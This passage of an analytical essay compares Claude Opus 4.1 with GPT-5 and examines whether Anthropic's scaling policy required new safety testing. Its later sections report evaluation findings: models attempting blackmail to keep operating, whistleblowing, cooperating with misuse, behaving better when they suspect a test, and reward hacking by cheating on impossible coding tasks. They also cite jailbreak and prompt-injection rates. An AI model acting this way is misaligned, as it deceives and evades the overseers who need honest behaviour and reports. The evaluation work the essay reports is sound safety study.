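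The researchers compared the models on 220 of these tasks. Experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled work from the human and a model. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for nine comparisons per task. The experts rated Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model tested.

Patwardhan and colleagues put GPT-5's share at 39.0% in an appendix on speed and cost, and define it as the share of outright wins. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* gives 38.8% and counts ties as well as wins, so the appendix figure probably includes ties too. If so, Opus 4.1 led by 8.8 points.

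The lead is probably not due to chance. Treating the two sets of 220 tasks as independent and ignoring the repeated grading gives a standard error of about 4.7 points for the difference, and the true figure should be lower. OpenAI also had no commercial reason to publish a result in which a rival won.

It is less certain what Opus 4.1's lead reflects. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 was especially good at presentation, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Opus 4.1 did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. The Decoder noted that PDFs, spreadsheets and the "other" category made up more than 80% of the work, and suggested that graders may have preferred attractive layout even when the content was no better.

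Some of GPT-5's formatting faults were also easy to fix. Black squares had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. When the researchers prompted it to convert its work to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five points. That is more than half the gap between it and Opus 4.1, though they did not try a similar prompt on that model.

The two models also had different tools. The researchers used Claude through Anthropic's app to get its new feature for creating and analysing files. They gave GPT-5 web search, a tool for running code and some extra software libraries. GDPval is therefore closer to a comparison of two products than of two models.

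The grading was not fully blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person, so experts may have guessed which company's model they were reading. Human graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

### Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Opus 4.1 scores 144.4, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.3 to 146.2, entirely below GPT-5's score. GPT-5 has no interval because its score is fixed.

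The leading score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so the 5.6-point gap between Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 represents about five months of progress. The update from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 added 1.4 points. At release, GPT-5 ranked first among the models Epoch AI tracked, and Opus 4.1 ranked sixth.

The index's single score doesn't show where the gap between the two models comes from. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure based mainly on software work. At that rate, GPT-5's time horizon would be more than twice that of Opus 4.1, but METR found a much smaller difference.

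METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model runs. METR gives each model about six attempts at every task and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

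On METR's original set of 170 tasks, METR (2026) lists a horizon of 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 (95% confidence interval 56 to 215) and 138 minutes for GPT-5 (68 to 281). GPT-5's horizon is 21% longer, but the intervals mostly overlap. One of the method's main developers warned in a METR (2026) note on its limits that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Because the errors in two models' horizons are correlated, comparisons are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, but not enough to make this gap convincing.

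METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, to 214 minutes. That change was far larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. METR did not include Opus 4.1 in that round.

Epoch AI's pages give a time horizon of 3 hours 23 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 54 minutes for Opus 4.1, which makes GPT-5's look 78% longer. The comparison is misleading because the Opus 4.1 figure matches the old set of tasks, while the GPT-5 figure evidently comes from the new set.

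### The difference in price

OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, against Anthropic's $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1. A job with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens cost:

| Model | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | $1.50 | $0.75 | $2.25 |
| GPT-5 | $0.125 | $0.10 | About $0.23 |

Opus 4.1 cost ten times as much as GPT-5 for this job. The ratio approaches 12 for jobs that are mostly input and 7.5 for jobs that are mostly output.

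The difference in cost changes more if the models use different numbers of tokens. Reasoning is billed as output, so a model that reasons for longer costs more even if its final answer is short. If GPT-5 at high effort produced 50,000 output tokens for the same job, it would cost about 63 cents, and Opus 4.1 would cost only 3.6 times as much. GPT-5 would have to produce more than 210,000 output tokens to cost more than Opus 4.1.

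The number of turns also affects the cost, because an agent resends its growing history each turn. With 2,000 tokens added per turn, 20 turns use 420,000 input tokens and 40 turns use 1.64 million. If Opus 4.1 finished a task in 20 turns and GPT-5 needed 40, the input would cost $6.30 for Opus 4.1 and $2.05 for GPT-5, a ratio of about three instead of 12. Both companies' discounts for repeated text would lower these bills. The companies also split text into tokens differently, so the same file can produce different token counts.

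Little published evidence shows what the ratio was in practice. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens and 45% fewer tool calls than o3 on SWE-bench Verified, but did not compare it with Claude. Patwardhan and colleagues could not obtain cost estimates for Claude on GDPval.

OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 mini undercut Opus 4.1 even further. It cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, so the example job would cost 4.5 cents, a fiftieth of its price with Opus 4.1. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 mini scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified. On Epoch AI's index, it scores 145.9, about the same as Opus 4.1.

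### Which model led

GPT-5 was clearly better at mathematics and probably better at science questions. It was also much cheaper per token, so Opus 4.1 would have needed to use far fewer tokens to match its cost.

Neither model was shown to be better at coding. GPT-5 was slightly ahead in the headline scores, on METR's tasks and on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, while Opus 4.1 was slightly ahead on the commercial part. Each lead was either small enough to be due to chance or dependent on the choice of scaffold, problems or spending limit. Opus 4.1 had a fairly firm lead in producing professional documents, at least when used through Anthropic's application, but part of that lead came from formatting, and a better prompt could improve GPT-5's formatting.

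## Whether Anthropic's safety policy required new testing

As far as outsiders can tell, the RSP did not require Anthropic to run a full round of dangerous-capability tests on Opus 4.1. The update came too soon after Opus 4 to meet one of the policy's two criteria, and it very probably did not meet the other, which measures capability, though Anthropic published no figure. But the capability criterion is poorly suited to models made by further training, so a much larger update might also not have required full testing.

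### The rule in section 3.1

Version 2.2 of the policy has two stages of testing, a preliminary assessment and a full, comprehensive one. A model needs a comprehensive assessment only if Anthropic finds in the preliminary stage that it is "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. Anthropic applies this check to both new and existing models, so it may have to do more testing even without releasing a model.

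A model is notably more capable if it meets at least one of two criteria:

1. It performs notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, meaning a gain of four times or more in effective compute.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing network, and the other ways include better prompts and scaffolds.

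Anthropic counts the six months on the calendar because it had no metric for the size of these improvements.

If a model meets neither criterion, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, may still order a comprehensive assessment. If the officer does not order one, "no further testing is necessary". The officer cannot waive an assessment that the criteria require. Where the policy's wording is unintentionally ambiguous, the officer or the chief executive decides.

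In the addendum for Opus 4.1, Anthropic gives the two criteria and quotes the clause about further testing, but leaves out the officer's discretion to order it. The addendum concludes that new evaluations "were therefore not required", which follows only if the officer also chose not to order any. Presumably the officer did choose not to, since Anthropic ran a lighter set of tests and called them voluntary. Anthropic has not said whether the officer considered the question.

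Section 3.1 also doesn't quite fit Opus 4.1, because its stated aim is to check that ASL-2 is still enough, and Opus 4 was already under ASL-3. For models under ASL-3, later parts of the policy require Anthropic to follow the same two-stage procedure to rule out the next set of thresholds.

### What a comprehensive assessment involves

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic has to show that a model is unlikely to reach any relevant capability threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible techniques.

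For each threshold, Anthropic starts with threat models that map who might cause the harm, how they might do it, and which gaps in the model's abilities prevent it. It must also argue that it has left no substantial danger untested. It then runs evaluations that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and checks that low scores reflect the model's abilities rather than a badly designed test.

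The policy also requires elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so Anthropic has to test versions without the safety training that could cause refusals and hide an ability. It also has to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Anthropic makes informal forecasts of how much scores will rise with further training and better techniques before the next full round of testing.

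Anthropic's staff put the findings in a capability report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the model is far enough below the thresholds. If they release the model, they share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If they cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold, the stricter safeguards apply, as they did for Opus 4.

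Under the policy, testing and the decision should "ideally" be complete within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, which need not happen at a release.

### Applying the rule to Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August, 75 days after Opus 4. Counted from that earlier release, six months would have ended on 22 November. The policy does not specify whether the count starts with the assessment or the release, but six months had not passed in either case, because the count would have had to start by 5 February and Opus 4's training data ran to March.

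On effective compute, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4.1 "does not meet either criterion relative to Claude Opus 4". It gave no estimate and did not explain how it reached this conclusion.

The policy contains figures for a rough check. In it, Anthropic estimates that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic got this figure by multiplying a 4.2-fold yearly growth in computation, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements made after the initial training. The 3-fold figure is an informal guess. At that pace, a fourfold gain takes log 4 / log 35 of a year, or 4.7 months, and the gain in 75 days would be about 2.1-fold.

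That is an industry average and includes no data on Opus 4.1. A second check can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the update added 1.4 points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the leading score accelerated by 90% from April 2024. If the score now rises by 14 points a year, it rose by about 7.4 points a year before then, roughly the period that Anthropic's 35-fold estimate covers. If 7.4 points correspond to a 35-fold gain, 1.4 points correspond to 35^(1.4/7.4), or about twofold.

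Both checks come out well below four, but they are crude. If Opus 4.1's true score were at the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval and Opus 4's score were exact, the gain would be 3.2 points, and the same formula would give between four and five. The index also measures general ability rather than ability in the risk-relevant domains the policy covers. Anthropic is probably right, but it could have settled the matter by publishing one number.

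### Why effective compute is hard to apply to an update

To measure effective compute, a developer trains a series of models with increasing amounts of computation and plots their performance. The developer can then use the plot to find how much computation the old method would have needed to match a new model's performance.

Suppose that a model's error in predicting text falls by 5% with every doubling of computation. A fourfold increase is two doublings, which cut the error by 9.75%. If a new model's error is 3% lower than the old one's, the gain is log 0.97 / log 0.95, or 0.59 doublings, which is a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute. This holds even if the developer used a better algorithm and no extra computation.

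The difficulty is deciding which model to measure. Anthropic's policy ties effective compute to the performance of "a pretrained model". In pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then improve the network through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and whatever led to success is strengthened. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining.

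Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 probably share one pretrained network. If so, on a strict reading, they have the same effective compute, and post-training could not produce the fourfold increase in the criterion, however much it improved the model. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, read the criterion this way when Anthropic introduced the current wording, adding "excluding post-training" in brackets after the fourfold figure.

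Anthropic's own data show that such a measure can miss gains in capability. Pretraining loss is the standard measure of a pretrained model's error in predicting text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. According to a summary of his figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news item, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. Judged by loss alone, neither upgrade would have come close to a fourfold gain.

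OpenAI's models show a similar pattern over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the company's figures put GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together on pretraining, despite being almost three years apart. He concluded that a measure of pretraining misses "at least half the picture". Kaplan and Mowshowitz were both writing about a proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss, but the same limitation applies to the 2025 rule.

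The first criterion could also be read more loosely. It begins with performance on automated tests, so Anthropic could have compared the finished models' scores and converted the difference into computation. The result would depend heavily on which tests Anthropic chose.

To illustrate what its second criterion covers, Anthropic's policy links to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper estimates, for a range of post-training techniques, how much more training computation a model without the technique would need to match the score of a model with it. Most of the techniques improved scores as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation.

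The size of the gain varied greatly between tasks. One of Davidson and colleagues' cases is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. Fine-tuning improved instruction-following by more than a 3,900-fold increase in computation would have. On some other language tests, the gain was equivalent to a more than 130-fold increase, and on many there was no gain. They took these figures from other researchers' experiments and do not have high confidence in any single one, but the gains would still vary widely even if the figures contained large errors.

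Any overall figure therefore depends on the weights. If an update is worth a 100-fold increase on one kind of test and no gain on another, averaging the two on a logarithmic scale with equal weights gives a tenfold overall gain, and the developer has to run a comprehensive assessment. If the first kind of test counts for only a fifth of the total, the gain is 2.5-fold and no assessment is required. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets related to its thresholds, such as coding and science, but the policy does not give the weights and describes the whole method as an open research question.

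The six-month criterion was meant to cover post-training. It measures only elapsed time, so an update that transforms a model in ten weeks counts the same as one that barely changes it. A fixed interval also covers more progress when progress speeds up. At the faster pace that Epoch AI found, six months yield roughly as much improvement as eleven months did before April 2024.

### How small updates add up

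A developer could in principle release many small updates, each below the threshold, and end up with a far more capable model that it had never fully tested. For example, it might release an update every 75 days, each multiplying effective compute by 1.5. Whether the policy allows this depends on which model is the baseline.

| Update | Days since the last full assessment | Gain over the last fully assessed model | Gain over the previous release |
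|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 150 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Third | 225 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 300 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

The fourth update passes the fourfold mark when measured against the last fully assessed model. But if the baseline moves with every release, no update passes it, and the company could multiply effective compute by 1,000 in 18 steps without a comprehensive assessment.

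The policy's text supports the fixed baseline. Section 3.1 compares a model with "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment", and Opus 4.1 did not undergo one. Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no human participant trials, and did not present them as comprehensive. Opus 4 therefore remained the baseline for later models. On the same reading, time is also counted from the last comprehensive assessment, and in this example it forces a new assessment by the third update, before the gain in effective compute does.

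The policy leaves some slack in the timing, because Anthropic promises to make preliminary assessments "routinely" without giving an interval. Stein-Perlman objected that a company could check a model after five and a half months, find that no assessment was due, check again two months later, and so go well past six months without one. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy read it as already promising an assessment at least every six months. Another commenter disagreed, because the new wording sets when testing starts, not when it ends, but thought that change was reasonable. The first version had implied that each round must be finished within three months of the last, and the commenter presumed that this was why Anthropic had overrun by three days. Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic intended to wait no more than six months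 but still wanted a commitment that outsiders could check.

The question soon stopped mattering in practice for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), published that September, includes risk analyses that the company says the RSP requires, so Opus 4.1 did not begin a long series of untested updates.

### Whether the threshold was too loose

In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, Mowshowitz defended the idea of a threshold, arguing that a hypothetical version 4.0.1 should not need a full round of testing. A comprehensive assessment takes specialists weeks, and for a very small update it would mostly reproduce the previous results with some random variation. Anthropic's first policy required testing every three months as well as after every fourfold gain. The company had already extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because frequent rounds were taking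 time away from more thorough tests and better methods. The change did not affect Opus 4.1, which came out about two weeks before the old limit would have been reached, counting from Opus 4's release.

Another drawback of testing every model before release, according to Stein-Perlman, is that it delays the release, which gives the developer a reason to rush the tests. He thought six months was fine for 2024. But he expected that once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, he would be uncomfortable with the arrangement and want the final model tested before release. By August 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model had crossed a weapons threshold, so the first of these conditions had been at least partly met.

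Mowshowitz also had doubts about this threshold. He wrote that the criteria seemed "a little loose now that we're seeing them tested in practice". He did not elaborate, but an earlier release gives his view some support. In June 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reported that the new model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, up from 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the last model the company had fully assessed. Anthropic nevertheless judged the gain to be below fourfold effective compute. By that standard, a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is far below the threshold. But a rule that does not count a 26-point gain on a realistic coding test as notable sets a very high bar, especially when autonomous software work is one of the abilities it is supposed to track.

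In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet anyway, with help from the UK government's AI Safety Institute and METR, and argued that regular testing before a release was important even where the policy did not require it. For the upgraded version that autumn, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records joint testing by the British and American institutes and an independent assessment by METR. Anthropic often did more than the policy required, which is reassuring about its conduct in those cases but does not answer the criticism of the rule, because a company under pressure can drop voluntary tests without breaking any commitment.

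A better defence of the fourfold interval is that a full assessment is supposed to leave room for growth. The first version of the policy had a sixfold buffer, and a model that stays below a threshold with that margin should not cross it after a fourfold gain. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts, saying that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be, but it kept the fourfold interval. Whether a fourfold gain is safe now depends on how far below the threshold the last model was. A footnote in the policy addresses this by letting the officer limit further training to less than a fourfold gain when a model is only just below a threshold and the ASL-3 measures are not ready.

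On balance, the rule seems to have led to the right decision for Opus 4.1, partly because the update was small. The main weakness was verification, because Anthropic chose the tests, made the estimate and applied the exemption, while outsiders saw only the conclusion. The policy provides for a yearly outside review, but only of whether the company followed its procedures, not of whether its judgements were correct. Publishing the estimate, even with a wide range, would have had little downside. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has since introduced a different structure, built around periodic risk reports.

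### What it means to inherit ASL-3

The exemption mattered less because Opus 4.1 kept Opus 4's safeguards. Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. If the update had pushed Opus 4.1 over it, the required protections would already have been in place.

The security measures protect the new weights as they did the old ones. The programs that monitor inputs and outputs run separately from the model, so they can check the new one too, although it might phrase dangerous information in ways they detect less reliably. Further training can weaken the model's refusals, which is a reason to test them again after any update. The policy requires Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but not for each new model.

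The remaining question was whether Opus 4.1 needed more than ASL-3, and Anthropic focused its voluntary tests on ruling out ASL-4. For weapons, the next threshold is substantial help to a state programme, which Anthropic defines as enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Mowshowitz thought that Opus 4.1 very clearly did not need ASL-4, and that a small update was extremely unlikely to cross another important threshold so soon after the last one.

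A model reaches the AI research threshold called AI R&D-4 when it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Despite its number, this threshold requires only ASL-3 security under version 2.2, which Opus 4.1 already had. But Anthropic would also have to make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals, and inheriting ASL-3 would not have met that requirement. A model reaches the next threshold, AI R&D-5, when it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, to roughly a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year. That threshold requires at least ASL-4 security.

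Inheriting the previous model's safeguards offers much less protection when that model is at a lower safety level. Claude Sonnet 4 was still under ASL-2 in August 2025. An update of the same size to that model would also have been exempt from testing, but if it had crossed the weapons threshold, Anthropic would have released it without the required safeguards.

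## What Anthropic tested anyway, and what it left out

Anthropic's policy did not require new tests for Opus 4.1, but the company ran a shortened round and published the results in the addendum. Anthropic found almost no change in dangerous abilities and a clear improvement in refusing harmful requests. The new model may also have been slightly more prone to reward hacking, which means using a loophole to satisfy the literal terms of a task. Anthropic used only automated tests for dangerous abilities, so it could not assess questions that need human testers.

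### The tests Anthropic dropped

Anthropic skipped all tests that needed human participants, because automated tests gave quick and repeatable results. It also gave low priority to tests where models already scored so high that another run would not be informative. The May system card reports Opus 4's results on the main tests that Anthropic left out.

| Dropped test | Result for Opus 4 | What it could have shown for Opus 4.1 |
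|---|---|---|
| Trial with human participants | People drafting a hypothetical bioweapons plan scored 63% with the model and 25% without it | Whether the update gave novices more help |
| Sessions with biosecurity experts | Substantially higher risk in some areas, but critical errors in others | Dangerous help that no fixed question covers |
| Tests by the US and UK government institutes | Not published in the card | Whether outsiders agreed with Anthropic |
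| Second suite of AI-research tasks | 0.355, with 0.6 as the line for concern | Progress towards doing a junior researcher's job |
| Staff survey | None of four researchers thought it could replace a junior colleague | Usefulness in real research |
| Single-request tests in other languages | Included in the overall refusal rate | Weaker refusals outside English |

In the trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write their plans. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the unaided group. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8 and significantly higher at a ratio of five. If the unaided score had stayed at 25%, a group using Opus 4.1 would have reached the 2.8 ratio by scoring 70%, only seven points more than the Opus 4 group.

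But it was reasonable to leave the trial out. Each score had a margin of 13 points either way, so another trial of that size could not have reliably detected a seven-point rise. A worse result would also have changed little, because the trial tested whether a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, and Opus 4.1 already had them.

Leaving out the expert sessions is harder to justify. In one of them, a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days checking whether Opus 4 could help experts design new biological threats, which is the ASL-4 question. The specialist found some help in at least one place, but not enough for substantial concern. Anthropic's ASL-4 conclusion on biology for Opus 4.1 depends instead on two automated tests. One is a set of "creative biology" questions, which the company said in May it did not treat as strong evidence for ruling out ASL-4. The other is a set of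 six computational tasks, some of which models could partly solve by finding published answers. Because that flaw raises scores, a low score on those tasks is still reassuring. But two days with one expert would have taken little extra work and addressed the main question still open.

The government tests also mattered because Anthropic does not run its own tests for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. It relies on analysis by the two institutes for chemical risks and works with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on the other two. It arranged no new government tests before releasing Opus 4.1, so the addendum's section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons contains only biology results. Anthropic argued that the May assessments remained relevant, which is plausible for an update this small.

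Leaving out the AI-research suite was safer, because Opus 4.1 would have had to score 69% higher than Opus 4 to reach the threshold for concern. The staff survey results were similarly far from their threshold, which would be met if at least half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher, or if their median estimate was that it made them at least three times as productive.

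Anthropic also published no new results for ambiguous requests, long conversations or StrongREJECT, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks. In May, at least one jailbreak had worked on 18% of StrongREJECT prompts for Opus 4 without extended thinking, compared with 7% for Sonnet 4. The shortened round of testing did not show whether this known weakness had improved. *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* mentions that a well-known jailbreaker got past the new model's refusals immediately.

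### Biology, AI research and hacking

Opus 4.1's biology scores were close to Opus 4's. It did slightly better on two of the six computational tasks and scored 0.48 on the creative biology questions, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4 (both ±0.09). The two models' scores differed by no more than 0.02 on each of four sets of questions about laboratory work. On two long virology tasks, Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 on one, up from 0.84, and 0.67 on the other, down from 0.72.

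Anthropic summarised these results as "substantially below concerning thresholds". That can only refer to the ASL-4 thresholds, because both Opus models exceeded the ASL-3 threshold on the first virology task. Anthropic had set that threshold at 0.80 for the virology tasks in May.

In May, Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and based its safety decision on the highest scores from any version. Anthropic does not mention such versions of Opus 4.1. The new model refused harmful requests more often, so refusals could have hidden a small gain in ability. Refusals had not been much of a problem in testing Opus 4, whose ordinary version did better on the first virology task than the version without refusal training.

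On AI research, Opus 4.1 did worse than Opus 4 on six of seven measures.

| Task | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code, best speed-up | 72.65× | 58.47× | Opus 4 |
| Forecasting a time series, lowest error | 6.15 | 6.541 | Opus 4 |
| Building a scaffold for a weaker model, best score | 0.625 | 0.425 | Opus 4 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model, average best speed-up | 2.993× | 2.837× | Opus 4 |
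| Training a simulated four-legged robot, best score | 1.25 | 1.183 | Opus 4 |
| Writing a compiler, basic tests passed | 64.44% | 74.4% | Opus 4.1 |
| Writing a compiler, advanced tests passed | 9.44% | 6.81% | Opus 4 |

This is weak evidence that the update made the model worse at research. Chance alone would put one model or the other ahead on at least six of the seven about an eighth of the time. Several of the scores are also the best of many runs, so they depend heavily on luck. If a model achieves a 70-fold speed-up in one run out of 20 on average, ten runs have only a 40% chance of including one. A developer trying to rule out a danger is right to look at the best run, because it shows what the model can do, but it is a poor way to measure a small change.

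In hacking, Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of security exercises, and Opus 4 solved 16. A model got credit for a challenge if it succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. The two-challenge gain may not be real either. In May, Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges. If the 35 all came from those 39, Opus 4 had solved at least 18 of them in May, because removing four challenges can remove at most four successes. Its score on the same challenges therefore fell by at least two, as much as Opus 4.1 gained over it. Chance or a change in the test setup could explain both differences.

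Anthropic's policy sets no formal threshold for hacking. In May the company had named simulated attacks on whole networks as key indicators of catastrophic risk, but it published no scores on them for Opus 4.1.

### The shrinking margin on hard software problems

Opus 4.1 moved most noticeably towards a threshold on the 42 problems in SWE-bench Verified that would take a person more than an hour. A model passes Anthropic's threshold if it solves more than half of them on average, meaning more than 21.

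| | Problems solved | Distance below 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 16.6 | 4.4 |
| Opus 4.1 | 18.4 | 2.6 |
| After one more gain of the same size | 20.2 | 0.8 |
| After two more | 22.0 | Above the threshold |

The update solved 1.8 more problems than its predecessor, closing 41% of the remaining gap to the threshold in 75 days. Anthropic published both scores and noted that the new model was still below the threshold, but did not comment on how quickly the gap was closing.

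The gain on these problems is probably real. Anthropic averages ten runs, and even if the result on every problem were random and independent in each run, the difference between two of these averages would have a standard error of about 1.4 problems. The actual standard error is probably lower, because models solve some problems every time and fail others every time.

Faulty problems could make the threshold look further away than it was, which would be a serious problem in a test that a developer uses to rule out a danger. OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the full benchmark. If the same share of this subset is flawed, about seven of the 42 problems may reject correct solutions. The threshold for the other 35 would be half of them, or 17.5, and Opus 4.1 would already have been above it if it had solved none of the flawed problems. Nobody has published an audit of the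 subset, so this calculation is only an illustration.

Opus 4.1 would not have needed stricter safeguards if it had crossed the threshold. The threshold is for what Anthropic calls a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, before a model reached the checkpoint, and Opus 4.1 already had that security. Opus 4 had also passed the checkpoint's only other automated test, so the 42 problems were the last automated test on which the models still fell short.

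### Refusals of harmful requests

The clearest change was in responses to requests that plainly broke Anthropic's rules. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of them, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4, which cut harmful responses from about 27 to 12 per 1,000 requests.

The two models' scores differ by 1.49 points. Anthropic gives margins of 0.29 and 0.43 points for the scores, which combine to a margin of 0.52 points for the difference. Anthropic doesn't define its margins, but the difference is 2.9 times the combined margin, so it would be statistically significant even if the margins were single standard errors rather than 95% intervals.

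The improvement came with no measurable increase in refusals of harmless requests. Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of them and Opus 4 refused 0.05%, a difference within the combined margin of error of 0.11 points. These figures don't support Mowshowitz's claim in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that the better refusals came with more refusals of benign requests.

The refusal scores in the May and August system cards are not comparable, because Anthropic changed the test in between. It added policy areas, replaced some prompts and limited the test to English. Opus 4 scored 98.43% in May but 97.27% on the revised test, where Opus 4.1 scored 98.76%. Opus 4.1's improvement was therefore 1.49 points on the same test, compared with 0.33 points when measured against the May figure. The August scores do not show how well Opus 4.1 refused in other languages.

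Anthropic described the two models as similar on several other risks without giving figures. These include child safety, political bias, malicious requests to models that control a computer or write code, and prompt injection, in which text on a web page or screen is written to take over the model's task. In May it had published figures for some of these risks. Opus 4, for example, had resisted 71% of prompt injections without extra safeguards and 89% with them. Without new figures, outsiders cannot tell how similar the results were. Anthropic did publish scores for both models on a standard test of social bias, and the differences were within the margin of error.

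### The automated audit

Anthropic also checked the model's conduct in long simulated conversations. An AI agent based on Opus 4 talked with the model in 290 scenarios, most of them extreme, such as an attempt to get help acquiring nuclear weapons or a chance for the model to change its own safeguards. The agent held 1,160 conversations with each model, four per scenario, lasting 24 to 64 turns. A model then scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on eight traits, including deception, cooperation with misuse and self-preservation.

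Opus 4.1 cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. Anthropic counted a conversation as cooperative if it scored above 5, but published only the relative reduction and not the two rates. The statistical strength of the result depends on those rates:

| Opus 4's rate | Opus 4.1's rate | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1.6 points |
| 4% | 3% | 1 point | 0.8 points |

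Only the first case would be convincing. Both standard errors are rough because they were calculated as if the conversations were independent, but each scenario was used in four of them. The result is more credible because the separate test of refusals had a result in the same direction.

Anthropic said concerning behaviour may have fallen slightly overall because the model cooperated less with misuse. Whistleblowing and self-preservation in extreme scenarios continued at about the same level. In a separate simulation where blackmail was the model's only way to keep operating, both models attempted it at rates Anthropic called concerning, with no significant difference between them. Anthropic ran that test on versions nearly identical to the released ones.

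Opus 4.1 also showed slightly more signs of suspecting that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. The increase was small, brought the model only to Sonnet 4's level and appeared only in scenarios with cues that a person would also have noticed. But it appeared in the same conversations as the fall in cooperation with misuse, and Anthropic did not report checking whether that fall remained after excluding the conversations in which the model seemed suspicious.

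The problem became much more serious with the next major model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model recognised many of Anthropic's alignment tests and usually behaved better than normal afterwards.

### Reward hacking

Anthropic measured reward hacking in three settings. The first was difficult coding problems that can lead a model to write code just to pass the visible tests. The second was impossible tasks in Claude Code, where the model must either admit that it cannot finish or cheat. The third was two of the environments Anthropic had used to train its models.

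| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting problems, hacks flagged by a classifier | 9% | 12% | 4% |
| Tempting problems, hacks found by hidden tests | 13% | 14% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | 51% | 52% | 51% |
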